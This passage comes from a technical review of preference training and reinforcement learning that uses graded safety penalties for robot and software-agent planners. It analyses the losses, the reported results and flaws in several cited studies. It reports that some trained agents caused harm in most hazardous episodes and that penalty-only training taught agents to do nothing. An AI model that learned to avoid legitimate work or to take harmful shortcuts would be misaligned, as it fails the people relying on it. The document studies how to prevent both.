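*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a finite penalty from the reward of an unsafe answer instead of setting the reward to minus infinity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this produces SafeDPO's margin. Replacing the unsafe label with a penalty score produces the severity-scaled margin of the offset loss by the same algebra. The derivation assumes that the preference labels reflect helpfulness alone, so it does not cover a validator that uses the same penalty to choose the preferred plan and to set the margin.

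With DPO's loss, a margin can at most double a pair's initial weight. Nguyen and colleagues also address this limit, deriving a family of losses, some of which have no ceiling on the weight. In one, the weight is $1 + e^{m-h}$, so a pair with a margin of 4 starts with about 28 times the weight of a pair with no margin. A pair with that margin would get the same weight even if the validator had reported the collision by mistake.

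### A violation term with no gradient

A developer might instead leave the DPO loss alone and add a penalty for violations. Kulkarni, Sawa and colleagues (2025), in *PKG-DPO*, do this for a model that gives welding advice, where a wrong current or temperature can damage equipment or injure someone. Their loss is

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_1 V(y) + \lambda_2(1-C(y)) + \lambda_3(1-R(y))\big]$$

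$V(y)$ adds up the violations in an answer, each multiplied by a weight and a severity score. $C(y)$ and $R(y)$ reward the use of relevant concepts and valid chains of reasoning.

The average is over answers in the fixed dataset $D$. An answer that recommends a dangerous current has the same $V(y)$ however likely the model is to write it, so the term doesn't depend on the model's weights and its gradient is zero. The total gradient is therefore DPO's gradient multiplied by $\alpha$, which amounts to a lower learning rate. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and would cancel most of that effect.

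A developer could give the term a gradient by sampling answers from the model during training and making each one less likely in proportion to its violations. This is reinforcement learning, which DPO was designed to avoid. Putting the severity score in the margin also works, because the margin changes the weight of an existing gradient.

Kulkarni and colleagues nevertheless report that their model broke a physical constraint in 6.3% of answers, compared with 23.4% for plain DPO, and that the rate of critical violations fell from 8.7% to 1.4%. The printed term cannot have caused this improvement, so the software may compute it differently, or the training data may have differed between methods. A version that used the knowledge graph without the physics constraints had a slightly lower rate of critical violations, 1.2%. The results therefore do not support severity weighting in particular.

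### Ranking several actions by risk

A training objective can also rank more than two options by severity. In *Safety-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models via Plackett-Luce Preference Learning with NLL Regularization*, a 2026 study of a driving model, Li, Thompson and colleagues altered an expert's action in each scene to make two or three worse ones, which they graded from low to critical risk. At a red light, for example, slowing down without stopping is a medium risk and driving through at full speed is critical.

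The loss extends DPO to a ranked list of $M$ actions, with the expert's action first and the most dangerous last:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\sum_{j=i}^{M}\exp(\beta r_j)}, \qquad r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Each term measures how strongly the model favours one action over all the actions ranked below it. With two actions, the formula reduces to plain DPO. Only the order matters, so a critical fault ranked just below a high-risk one has the same effect as a low-risk fault would have in that position.

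Li and colleagues weight scenes by varying $\beta$. They set it to 0.35 for turns, pedestrians and red lights and 0.12 for ordinary driving, which makes the initial gradient 2.9 times as large in the dangerous scenes. This advantage fades during training because a larger $\beta$ also widens the implicit reward gap, so the loss flattens sooner. For a pair of actions, the two gradients are equal once training has shifted the log-probability difference by about 6 nats. After a shift of 10 nats, the dangerous scene's gradient is only about 37% of the ordinary scene's. By contrast, a severity margin has a modest effect at the start that grows as training continues.

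The model was tested on 12 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with five runs per route. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with an infraction score, where 1 means no infractions.

| Training method | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.74 | 63.0% | 0.869 |
| Plain DPO | 55.63 | 63.5% | 0.880 |
| Risk ranking | 55.87 | 64.0% | 0.880 |
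| Risk ranking and scene weights | 56.42 | 64.3% | 0.887 |
| Risk ranking, scene weights and imitation term | 58.26 | 65.9% | 0.891 |

Ranking by risk did not improve the infraction score over plain DPO. The largest gain after plain DPO came from the imitation term, which counters likelihood displacement by rewarding the expert's action directly.

The effect of the scene weights is unclear. In a separate test with the imitation term and a fixed $\beta$ of 0.2, the driving score was again 58.26. Either the scene weights add nothing once the imitation term is present, or the same result appears in both tables by mistake. Turns make up seven-eighths of the examples with the highest weight, and pedestrians and red lights make up the rest, so the weighting mostly teaches the model to turn correctly.

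### Keeping the skill while removing the danger

An imitation term matters even more in *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026), which adapts DPO to control policies. A control policy is a network that turns the robot's current state directly into a motor command, without writing a plan. The method starts from a skilled but unsafe policy, 100 recordings of safe behaviour and 20 of unsafe behaviour.

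Two recordings almost never contain exactly the same state, so they can't supply ready-made pairs. For each state $s$ in a safe recording, the method therefore treats the recorded action $a^+$ as preferred and an action drawn from the current policy as rejected. Its loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma(h) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)$$

When a recording is unsafe, the objective treats the policy's own action as the preferred one and drops the imitation term. The policy's action may be no safer than the recorded one, so some labels are wrong. But training keeps comparing the recordings with what the policy would do now, so the comparisons include faults that a fixed set of pairs would miss.

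Verma and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, and average safety costs stayed within the limit on 11. Copying the safe recordings met the limit on 6. On a running task, the method reduced the cost from 8 to 0.15 times the limit, while the reward fell from 0.99 to 0.86. The reward fell more on other tasks, including from 0.95 to 0.41 on one that involved rolling a ball.

Without the imitation term, costs fell further, but the policy lost most of its skill within the first 10,000 training steps. The method sorts recordings only into safe and unsafe, so, like SafeDPO, it cannot penalize worse violations more heavily.

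### Why GRPO hardly notices a larger penalty

GRPO seems a natural way to use graded penalties, since it takes a numerical reward for every plan. But the usual version divides each plan's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training makes that plan more or less likely. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this division removes most of the effect of a larger penalty.

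Suppose a planner writes eight plans for going through a doorway whose far side it can't see, and the validator runs each plan in a simulation where a person is occasionally standing there. Five plans go straight through and succeed, earning 1 each. Two stop to look first and earn 0.8 each because of the delay. One goes straight through and hits someone, so its reward is minus the penalty.

| Plan | Advantage, penalty 1 | Advantage, penalty 4 | Advantage, penalty 8 |
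|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a person | −2.62 | −2.64 | −2.64 |
| Goes straight and succeeds | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Looks first | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Making the penalty eight times as large strengthens the training signal against the collision by less than 1%. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the colliding plan's advantage would go from −1.7 to −7.8. Dong and colleagues prove that with $G$ plans and one violation, the violation's advantage approaches $-\sqrt{G-1}$ as the penalty grows, which is −2.65 for a group of eight. The advantage of looking first rises with the penalty, but it always stays below that of going straight and succeeding.

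Dividing by the group's standard deviation can erase differences in severity between groups. If seven plans have no faults and the eighth makes a detour with a penalty of 0.2, the detour's advantage is −2.65. A collision with a penalty of 8 in an otherwise faultless group gets the same advantage. The size of a penalty still matters when a mild and a severe fault occur in the same group, because the division preserves their relative distances from the average.

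Groups without a collision make matters worse by pushing the planner to stop looking. If six plans go straight and succeed and two look first, the cautious plans each get an advantage of −1.73, however large the collision penalty is. If 2% of plans end in a collision, about 85% of groups of eight contain none.

### The penalty experiment and its remedy

Dong and colleagues tested this on software agents, using a benchmark of 1,295 ordinary business tasks such as deleting old database tables. Each task can contain a hidden hazard, which is present in about 12% of episodes on average. The agent can act immediately or spend extra steps checking. For two of the three models, the prompt also said to use as few tool calls as possible, which encouraged shortcuts. The table gives the share of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused harm.

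| Training method | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalty ×4 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| GRPO, penalty ×8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

GRPO increased harm partly because the benchmark keeps only tasks where acting at once earns more on average than checking first, by 0.03 to 0.30. The larger penalties are a better test because they can make checking the better choice. In a typical task with a 10% chance of a hazard and a penalty of 0.7, multiplying the penalty by eight lowers the average reward for acting at once by 0.49, more than that advantage. The agents still caused harm in about 95% of hazardous episodes.

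The remedy, tail-aware post-training (TAP), keeps the division but gives the worst results exponentially more weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-2A_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2A_j}}, \qquad A_i^{\text{TAP}} = 1 - G\,w_i$$

In the doorway group with a penalty of 1, the colliding plan's advantage falls from −2.62 to −6.86. The other seven plans all have advantages between 0.97 and 0.98, so delay barely lowers the advantages of the cautious ones.

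TAP reduced harm below the untrained level in all three models, and the agents still completed at least 94% of the hazard-free tasks. On a second benchmark, it eliminated Qwen3-8B's violations, which had occurred in 31% of hazardous episodes before training and 86% after GRPO. Most configurations were trained only once, and the ablations do not test the simplest alternative, ordinary GRPO with a larger penalty and no division by the standard deviation.

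TAP can't learn from collisions that never appear in a group. In the doorway example, its updates favour looking first only if at least about 75% of groups contain a collision, compared with 92% for GRPO. Dong and colleagues used groups of 32 episodes with a 12% hazard rate, so almost every group included a hazardous episode. A robot planner that rarely collides would need deliberately dangerous training scenes or much larger groups.

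### Why margins keep the severity

DPO does not divide by the spread of a group, so the argument against larger penalties does not apply to it unchanged. Suppose plans with penalties of 1, 4 and 8 are each paired with a faultless plan, and the margin is half the penalty difference, giving margins of 0.5, 2 and 4. The pairs start with weights of 0.62, 0.88 and 0.98, which fall to 0.03, 0.12 and 0.50 when their gaps reach 4. Rescaling the penalties within each task so that the worst plan always scores 1 would remove this distinction, just as GRPO does.

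The problem of rare hazards does carry over to robot planners. When nobody is behind a door, the validator ranks a quick plan above one in which the robot looks first, and training on that pair teaches the planner not to look. A larger margin on collision pairs doesn't affect this pair, because it involves no collision. The developer can avoid the problem by penalising plans in which the robot doesn't look, whether or not anyone was there.

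### Penalties alone teach inaction

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trains software agents with penalties of this kind. A program checks each action against fixed rules, such as reading a file before changing it, and penalises only the tokens of the action that breaks a rule. The penalty therefore applies even when the violation does no damage.

An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Li and Shi demonstrated this with a 30-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs, penalising invalid steps and giving no reward for finishing. In all three runs, the success rate fell to about zero. Adding a credit for progress fixed this in only one run of three, while training with positive rewards and no penalty worked every time. GRPO cannot recover from this collapse by itself, because once every answer in a group does nothing, all the advantages are zero.

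Their full recipe has five parts:

- a reward for completing the task, which remains the main reason to act
- a penalty on each action that breaks a rule
- a credit for the corresponding correct action, such as reading the file first
- a few scripted demonstrations of correct behaviour early in training
- a gradual removal of the penalties and credits once the agent follows the rules reliably

The task reward and the rule signals are normalised separately so that neither dominates the other. If the normalisation divides by the spread, it also removes differences in severity between groups. A developer who wants a larger penalty for a collision would have to apply the severity weight after normalising.

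On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the task reward solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Adding penalties without the credits and demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant. The full method did so consistently across five runs.

Demonstrations matter most when the agent never tries the correct action. In one test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt contained the rule, so every method based on rewards alone failed because there was nothing to reward. One demonstration was enough for perfect success on new examples. A robot planner that never looks through a doorway would also need demonstrations.

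Li and Shi also tested a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands. Trained with the penalty, the model averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained on the task reward alone. It stayed active, taking about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 without the penalty. But it solved few tasks either way, about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, so the test can't show whether penalties would reduce a more capable agent's performance.

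Even with a task reward, badly chosen rules can cause inaction. In an airline customer-service test, general rules such as confirming before making a call had little to do with solving the customer's problem, and the agent soon learned to avoid the risky calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect.

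Replacing the fixed rules with a learned judge also failed. In a customer-service test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the judge caught every violation but wrongly flagged about 6% of actions. Agents trained on its verdicts averaged 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks. With the fixed rules, they averaged 0.38 violations and completed 33%. Li and Shi blame the false alarms. But there were only three runs, and the reported spread around the 33% is exactly what one fully successful run and two failures would produce.

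## Results for symbolic and household task plans

Researchers usually train robot task planners in two stages. The model first learns to copy example plans through supervised fine-tuning, and preference training or reinforcement learning then starts from the fine-tuned model. A model that has had neither stage may fail only because it doesn't know the required output format, so the fairest test of the second stage compares the final model with the fine-tuned one.

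Most of this work uses open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found no documentation that any of the models they tested, including the proprietary ones, had been trained specifically for safe robot planning.

### Avoiding household hazards

*A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* introduces Safe-BeAl, a benchmark (SafePlan-Bench) and a training method (Safe-Align). The benchmark has 2,027 household tasks in eight hazard categories: fire and heat, poisoning, falls, electricity, sharp objects, choking, breakage and water. The researchers started from hazards that planners had caused in simulators, such as leaving a refrigerator open. They then had language models invent more tasks while playing roles such as a firefighter or a parent.

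The validator is a set of rules that link actions and final object states to hazard categories. For example, pouring cleaner straight onto the floor is a slip hazard, and ending the plan with the stove on is a fire hazard. A plan fails if it triggers any rule, so leaving a tap running counts the same as leaving the stove on.

The researchers used these rules to score plans in testing, but not to label the training data. In each of the 1,809 training pairs, the preferred plan came from an existing dataset of household activities, and a language model rewrote that plan into an unsafe one that a robot could still execute. The researchers then removed poor examples by hand.

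Safe-Align scores a plan $y$ without a reference model:

$$s(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\left(\mu\sum_{i\le k}\log\pi_\theta(a_i) + \sum_{i>k}\log\pi_\theta(a_i)\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the plan's $i$-th action, $|y|$ is its length, and the first $k$ actions are the same in both plans. The loss is $-\log\sigma(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\gamma)$, with $\beta = 2$, $\mu = 0.75$ and a fixed margin $\gamma$ of 1. The weight $\mu$ is meant to focus training on the point where the plans diverge, but it affects the loss only when one plan is longer, for instance because it includes a step to turn off the stove. If the plans have the same length, the shared actions add the same amount to both scores and cancel out, whatever the value of $\mu$.

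The researchers tested three models on 199 examples from 64 tasks held out of training. The table shows the change from supervised fine-tuning to Safe-Align. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of successful plans that were safe.

| Model | Safe plans | Successful plans | Safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.9% → 96.5% | 69.8% → 69.3% | 65.8% → 68.3% |
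| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 96.0% | 73.4% → 72.9% | 67.8% → 69.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.9% → 93.5% | 75.4% → 68.8% | 65.3% → 66.8% |

Safe-Align at least halved the number of unsafe plans. But each model produced only three to five more plans that were both safe and successful, because most of the additional safe plans failed at the task. On SafePlan-Bench's own tasks, the share of safe plans rose by 6 to 8 points, for example from 78.6% to 86.4% for Llama 3.1. That test did not measure success, so a plan that did very little could count as safe. All the results come from single training runs.

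In a further comparison using Llama 3.1, plain DPO produced safe plans for 82.0% of the SafePlan-Bench tasks, SimPO for 84.0%, and Safe-Align for 86.4%. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adds a fixed margin, but it also averages log-probabilities over the length of the answer and drops the reference model, so the margin may not explain its advantage over DPO. Safe-Align's settings list an imitation term that does not appear in its printed loss, and this term could also have improved its result.

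*SafeBranch* builds its pairs from the agent's mistakes. When a run breaks one of the benchmark's formal safety conditions, GPT-4o identifies the step responsible and suggests a correction. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent tries again with this suggestion. The pair contrasts the original action with the new one in the same situation and leaves out GPT-4o's suggestion.

On IS-Bench, a test of household safety, the untrained agent completed 65.6% of tasks but only 3.1% safely. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the safe completion rate to 21.9%, and SafeBranch raised it to 28.1%. Plain DPO on whole safe and unsafe runs scored zero, probably because two complete runs differ in many ways unrelated to safety. These rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that there were 32 test tasks and that SafeBranch beat fine-tuning by only two. On a variant with unfamiliar target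 objects, SafeBranch completed 46.9% of tasks safely, compared with 43.4% for fine-tuning.

Neither method distinguishes a severe hazard from a mild one in training. The information needed to do so is becoming available, since *CAPSafe* records the severity of each cause of a household hazard.

### Avoiding impossible and wasted steps

Other preference training targets plans that don't work. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SVLL*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose a robot's next action from a camera image in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms. Their first supervised stage hides the robot's earlier actions, so the model has to look at whether the microwave is already open instead of repeating a familiar sequence. The second stage restores the action history. The third uses a preference loss called Bias-DPO:

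$$L = a\,L_{\text{DPO}}^{(w)} - b\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \max\big(0,\ \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\tau\big)$$

The first term is DPO, except that it multiplies the change in the preferred answer's log-probability by a number $w$ greater than 1. If training lowers both answers' log-probabilities by 10, the gap in plain DPO stays the same, but with $w = 2$ it shrinks by $10\beta$, which discourages making the preferred answer less likely. The second term rewards the preferred answer directly. The third lowers the rejected answer's log-probability, but only while it is above a threshold $\tau$.

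The 1,000 rejected examples cover four faults:

- travelling to a target that the robot has already reached
- searching for an object that is already in view
- travelling again when the robot should put the object down
- failing to stop when the task is finished

The loss treats all four alike. They mostly waste time, and none of them is a collision or a danger to a person.

| Training | Successful tasks | Actions with a violation |
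|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 54.9% |
| Two supervised stages | 74.2% | 29.2% |
| Supervised stages and Bias-DPO | 78.4% | 26.3% |

The supervised stages therefore account for about 56 of the 60 points gained in task success. The success rates are all multiples of 1/97, which suggests that Bias-DPO added four successes in 97 episodes. Yang and colleagues argue that plain DPO would have done worse, but they did not test it, so their results don't show whether Bias-DPO's extra terms helped.

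The violation rates are also hard to compare across models. For the untrained model and three outside models, the violation rate and the rate of valid actions add up to exactly 100%. For SVLL's own versions, they add up to between 109% and 116%, so their violation rates seem to have been calculated differently. If a violation meant an invalid action, SVLL's rate would have fallen from 15.8% to 10.4% in the last stage.

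The fully trained SVLL model also controlled a real robot arm in nine tasks that combined moving, picking, placing, opening and closing, and completed five of them. RoboBrain2.0, a robot-planning model with 32 billion parameters, completed two. In one attempt, RoboBrain2.0 carried an apple to a microwave and tried to put it inside without opening the door. The violation rate was 4.35% for SVLL and 10.94% for RoboBrain2.0. The arm tests did not include SVLL without Bias-DPO, so the advantage may come entirely from the supervised stages.

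D2PO provides stronger evidence for the preference stage. In *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner*, Wang, Fei and colleagues (2025) used it to train planners on pairs that compare actions and pairs that compare descriptions of how the scene will look after an action. The second kind is meant to teach the model the consequences of its choices.

The researchers searched through possible plans in AI2-THOR, scoring each action with a hybrid validator. GPT-4o rated the action from 0 to 5, the simulator gave it 5 if it was executable and 0 if not, and the search continued only from actions whose two scores averaged at least 3.75. An impossible action could average no more than 2.5, so the search never continued from one. After the search reached the goal, each action on the successful path became the preferred answer, and the alternatives at the same step became the rejected ones. The scores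 guided the search but did not enter the loss. Some rejected alternatives may have been good, because a task can have several solutions.

| Model | Rooms | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO on actions | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Familiar | 44.6% | 53.9% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | New | 50.8% | 57.6% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Familiar | 41.3% | 49.5% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | New | 48.1% | 58.8% | 61.6% |
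| Llama 3.2 11B | Familiar | 43.0% | 46.1% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | New | 50.3% | 52.3% | 57.6% |

The table gives task success on 549 tests in familiar rooms and 646 in new ones. The new rooms had different layouts, but the six types of task were the same as in training. D2PO raised task success by 7 to 14 points over supervised fine-tuning for every model.

Wang and colleagues also had another language model classify the errors of Qwen2-VL in familiar rooms. Qwen2-VL failed 24% fewer tasks after D2PO than after fine-tuning. Inefficient steps, the mildest type of error, fell by 45% and missed preconditions by 33%, but incorrect uses of objects fell by only 11%. The training signal did not prioritize any type of error. The study did not measure danger to people or property.

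In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate tasks from English into PDDL, a formal planning notation. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, then finds the actions. The benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench, contains about 460,000 solvable tasks in 13 domains.

The researchers made preference pairs by altering correct PDDL files and running a validator and the planner on the results. The rejected file in each pair is either unsolvable or leads to a much worse plan than the original, and plain DPO treats both cases the same.

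The published results don't isolate the preference stage. On 1,000 held-out tasks, Fast Downward could solve 9.7% of the readable files from Llama 3.1 8B before training and 80.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Allowing up to five rounds of repair at run time raised this to 80.7%. Fine-tuning made one model, GPT-OSS-20B, worse. Its rate fell from 37.5% to 29.7%, and repair brought it back to 37.6%.

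With repair and Fast Downward, the trained Llama model also solved 87.3% of an outside set of 600 block-stacking tasks from a domain that was not in its training data. Jiang and colleagues did not test the untrained model with the same planner on that set, so it's unclear how much of the result came from training.

A solvable file may still describe the wrong task, so the researchers also compared the resulting plans with reference plans. They found that 81.2% of Llama's plans matched.

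### Rewards that rank the kinds of failure

Two systems from overlapping groups of researchers, SafeGen-LLM (Fan and colleagues) and SLoSa (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), use GRPO with rewards that depend on how a plan fails. SafeGen-LLM sorts plans into five classes with the VAL checker, and SLoSa uses a formal validator with the same classes. Both train on four symbolic domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects between rooms and tightening nuts. The safety rules include stacking blocks in a stable order and never using a faulty gripper.

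| Outcome | Reward in SafeGen-LLM | Reward in SLoSa |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 |
| Safe plan that misses the goal | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Safety violation | −0.9 to −0.6 | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Impossible action | −0.6 to −0.3 | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Unreadable plan | −1 | −1 |

Both systems rank a safety violation below a safe plan that misses its goal, but they rank impossible actions differently. Fan and colleagues rank an impossible action above a safety violation because it doesn't necessarily lead to an unsafe state, while Xu and colleagues rank it below a safety violation because it leaves no complete plan to check.

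Within each range, a plan earns more if it gets further. In SLoSa, a conventional planner finds the smallest number of actions needed to reach the goal from the starting state, $d_0$, and from the point of failure, $d$. If the reward range runs from $\ell$ to $h$, then

$$r = \ell + (h-\ell)\,\frac{\phi+1}{2}, \qquad \phi = \frac{d_0-d}{d_0+d}$$

Suppose a task needs ten actions, and a plan breaks a safety rule when five are still needed. Then $\phi$ is 1/3 and the reward is about −0.47.

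The classes measure severity only coarsely, because all safety violations share one range and a plan's position within it depends on progress, not harm. A dangerous act near the goal is therefore penalized less than a minor violation at the start. SafeGen-LLM's ranges also overlap between −0.4 and −0.3, although Fan and colleagues' definition requires them to be separate. A plan that gets 95% of the way before attempting an impossible action scores −0.315, higher than the −0.37 for a safe plan that meets a tenth of its goals.

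Before training, the models solved at most 1% of the tasks on average, mainly because their plans were unreadable or impossible. The next table shows the further change from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO, as a percentage of 200 test plans.

| System and model | Success | Safety violation | Impossible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen-LLM, Qwen3-14B | 87.0 → 95.5 | 4.0 → 0.5 | 8.0 → 4.0 |
| SafeGen-LLM, Llama 8B | 72.0 → 85.5 | 6.5 → 2.0 | 18.0 → 11.0 |
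| SLoSa, Qwen3-14B | 67.0 → 76.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 30.5 → 22.0 |
| SLoSa, Llama 8B | 62.0 → 74.0 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 30.5 → 18.0 |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-4B | 59.0 → 70.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 36.5 → 25.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the success in both systems, and GRPO added another 9 to 14 points. In SafeGen-LLM, GRPO also reduced safety violations, from 8 plans to 1 with Qwen and from 13 to 4 with Llama. SLoSa had almost no safety violations left for GRPO to remove, so its gain came from fewer impossible actions. Some violations may be hidden, because SLoSa's validator records only the impossible action when a plan breaks a safety rule and later attempts an impossible action.

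SLoSa's low violation rate came from its choice of training examples. Xu and colleagues kept only problems in which the safety rule ruled out the obvious plan but left another way to reach the goal. They then compared this selection with two others, using supervised fine-tuning alone on Qwen3-4B:

- With examples that had no safety rules, 35 of 200 plans reached the goal, and 28 of those broke a rule.
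- With examples that obeyed rules, half of which changed the plan, 112 reached the goal and 6 of those broke a rule.
- With only examples in which the rule changed the plan, 119 reached the goal and 1 of those broke a rule.

Neither study tests whether the order of the rewards matters. It probably mattered little in SLoSa, because its version of GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. A lone failure among successes therefore gets the same advantage whether the plan was unsafe or missed the goal. The order can affect training only when a group contains at least two kinds of failure.

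Few groups would have contained both an unsafe plan and a safe plan that missed the goal, which is the comparison that matters most. After fine-tuning, 0.5% of Qwen3-4B's test plans were unsafe and 1.5% were safe but missed the goal. If failures were independent and equally common in training, fewer than one group in 1,000 would contain both, or about two in the whole run of 2,000 groups. The real number was probably higher, because plans are sampled more randomly in training and failures cluster on difficult problems. SafeGen-LLM's printed formula subtracts the average reward without dividing by the spread, so its reward levels should have more influence. A direct test of the reward levels would be to retrain from the same fine-tuned model with the same reward for every readable failure.

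Both studies tested on new problems, but from the same four domains used in training. SafeGen-LLM trained only on formal notation. When Fan and colleagues gave the Qwen model the same problems in English, its success rate fell from 95.5% to 84.0%, and the number of plans with safety violations rose from 1 to 8. SLoSa trained on both formats and performed similarly on each.

The comparisons with larger models on SLoSa's test are less informative because Xu and colleagues made every model answer without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 26.5% of problems and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31.0%, and most of their failures came from impossible actions. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 large problems in each of two domains, taking about 100 seconds per problem.

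SLoSa also planned block-stacking for a small robot arm, with 30 trials for each version of Qwen3-4B. The validator accepted 17 plans from the fine-tuned model, of which the arm completed 13, and 19 from the GRPO model, of which it completed 14. The other accepted plans failed because the arm placed blocks inaccurately or could not reach the top of the stack. The symbolic validator does not check placement accuracy or reach.

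### Changes in violations and task success

The table compares each model after supervised fine-tuning with the result of preference training or reinforcement learning.

| Study and model | Validator | Severity used in training | Change in violations | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Align, Llama 3.1 8B | Hazard rules, for testing only | No | Unsafe plans: 10.6% → 4.0% | 73.4% → 72.9% |
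| SafeBranch | Formal conditions and GPT-4o | No | Tasks completed unsafely: 37.5% → 31.3% | 59.4% → 59.4% |
| SVLL, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Four categories of fault | No | Actions with a violation: 29.2% → 26.3% | 74.2% → 78.4% |
| D2PO, Qwen2-VL 7B | Simulator and GPT-4o | No | Missed preconditions: 212 → 141 | 44.6% → 58.1% |
| NL-PDDL-Bench | PDDL validator and planner | No | Preference stage not isolated | Preference stage not isolated |
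| SafeGen-LLM, Qwen3-14B | VAL | Order of failure classes only | Safety violations: 4.0% → 0.5% | 87.0% → 95.5% |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-14B | Formal validator | Order of failure classes only | Safety violations: 0% → 0%; impossible actions: 30.5% → 22.0% | 67.0% → 76.0% |

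## Results for motion in tight spaces and on real robots

In a tight space, success depends on positions in centimetres and angles in degrees, which the symbolic plans in the previous section leave out. Two studies have trained language models to write coordinates. They come closest to testing penalty-based training on confined motion, but both used only simulation. Most results on real robots come from models that output motion directly instead of writing a plan.

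### Through a series of narrow openings

Someone carrying a sofa through two doorways that are close together has to leave the first at an angle that works for the second. *Geometry-Aligned LLM Fine-Tuning for Sequential Narrow-Opening Planning* (Mahmud and Wang, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a two-dimensional version of this problem. The prompt gives the coordinates of the workspace, the rectangular obstacles and the object's corners, as well as the start and goal. The model answers with a fixed number of waypoints for each opening, each with a position and a heading.

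A conventional search algorithm, A*, then connects the waypoints into a continuous path, and a program checks the path against four criteria:

- boundary: every corner of the object stays inside the workspace
- obstacles: no corner lies inside an obstacle
- sweep: the first two conditions also hold between waypoints
- step size: the object never moves or turns by more than a set amount in one step

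The obstacle test checks only an object's corners, so it can miss a collision along the object's side. For example, a bar 2 m long and 0.2 m wide might be halfway through a 0.6 m opening in a wall 0.2 m thick. If the bar turns by 60 degrees, its sides cut into the wall, but all four corners are about 30 cm away from it. The program would miss this collision unless a corner entered the wall later. Mahmud and Wang used the same test for training and evaluation, so their success rates may include runs with such collisions.

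For training, the program turns the violations into a cost $C$ and then into a reward $R$:

$$C = w_b\sum_h C_b(h) + w_o\sum_h C_o(h) + w_s\sum_h C_s(h), \qquad R = \frac{1}{1+\alpha C}$$

At each pose $h$ on the path, $C_b$ sums the squared distances by which corners lie outside the workspace, $C_o$ sums the squared depths of corners inside obstacles, and $C_s$ squares any excess over the step limits. The $w$ terms are weights. The sweep has no separate term because the sums already cover the whole path. The printed definition of depth swaps its two cases, which would make the obstacle term always zero, so the software presumably uses the intended version.

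The reward is 1 for a faultless path and approaches 0 as the cost grows. With $\alpha = 1$, costs of 1, 9 and 99 give rewards of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The reward therefore falls much more between a clean path and a slightly faulty one than between a bad path and a terrible one. That suits a task in which any contact counts as failure, but not one in which a crash should count far more than a graze. The cost also measures depth rather than harm, so a path that cuts 5 cm into a wall has the same cost as one that cuts 5 cm into a person.

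In the first training stage, the model learned to copy solutions that people had made by steering the object with a keyboard. After each pass through the data, the model attempted every training scene, and the program added the first faulty waypoint and the type of fault to the prompt. The second stage used GRPO with the reward above on a new set of scenes.

Mahmud and Wang tested each version on 500 scenes like those in training and on 1,000 scenes whose openings, gaps and start positions were outside the training range.

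| Training | Success, familiar scenes | Collisions between waypoints, familiar scenes | Success, unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 56.0% | 2.1% |
| Copying human solutions | 54.6% | 22.8% | 10.4% |
| Copying, with failure notes | 71.0% | 16.0% | 31.8% |
| Copying, failure notes and GRPO | 92.6% | 5.4% | 77.3% |

GRPO helped most in unfamiliar scenes, where it raised success by 45 points. Some of this gain may come from the extra scenes rather than the reward, since no version copied solutions for those scenes. Mahmud and Wang also did not try a pass-or-fail reward, so the benefit of grading the violations is unknown. In principle, grading has an advantage when every path in a group fails, because it still shows which came closest.

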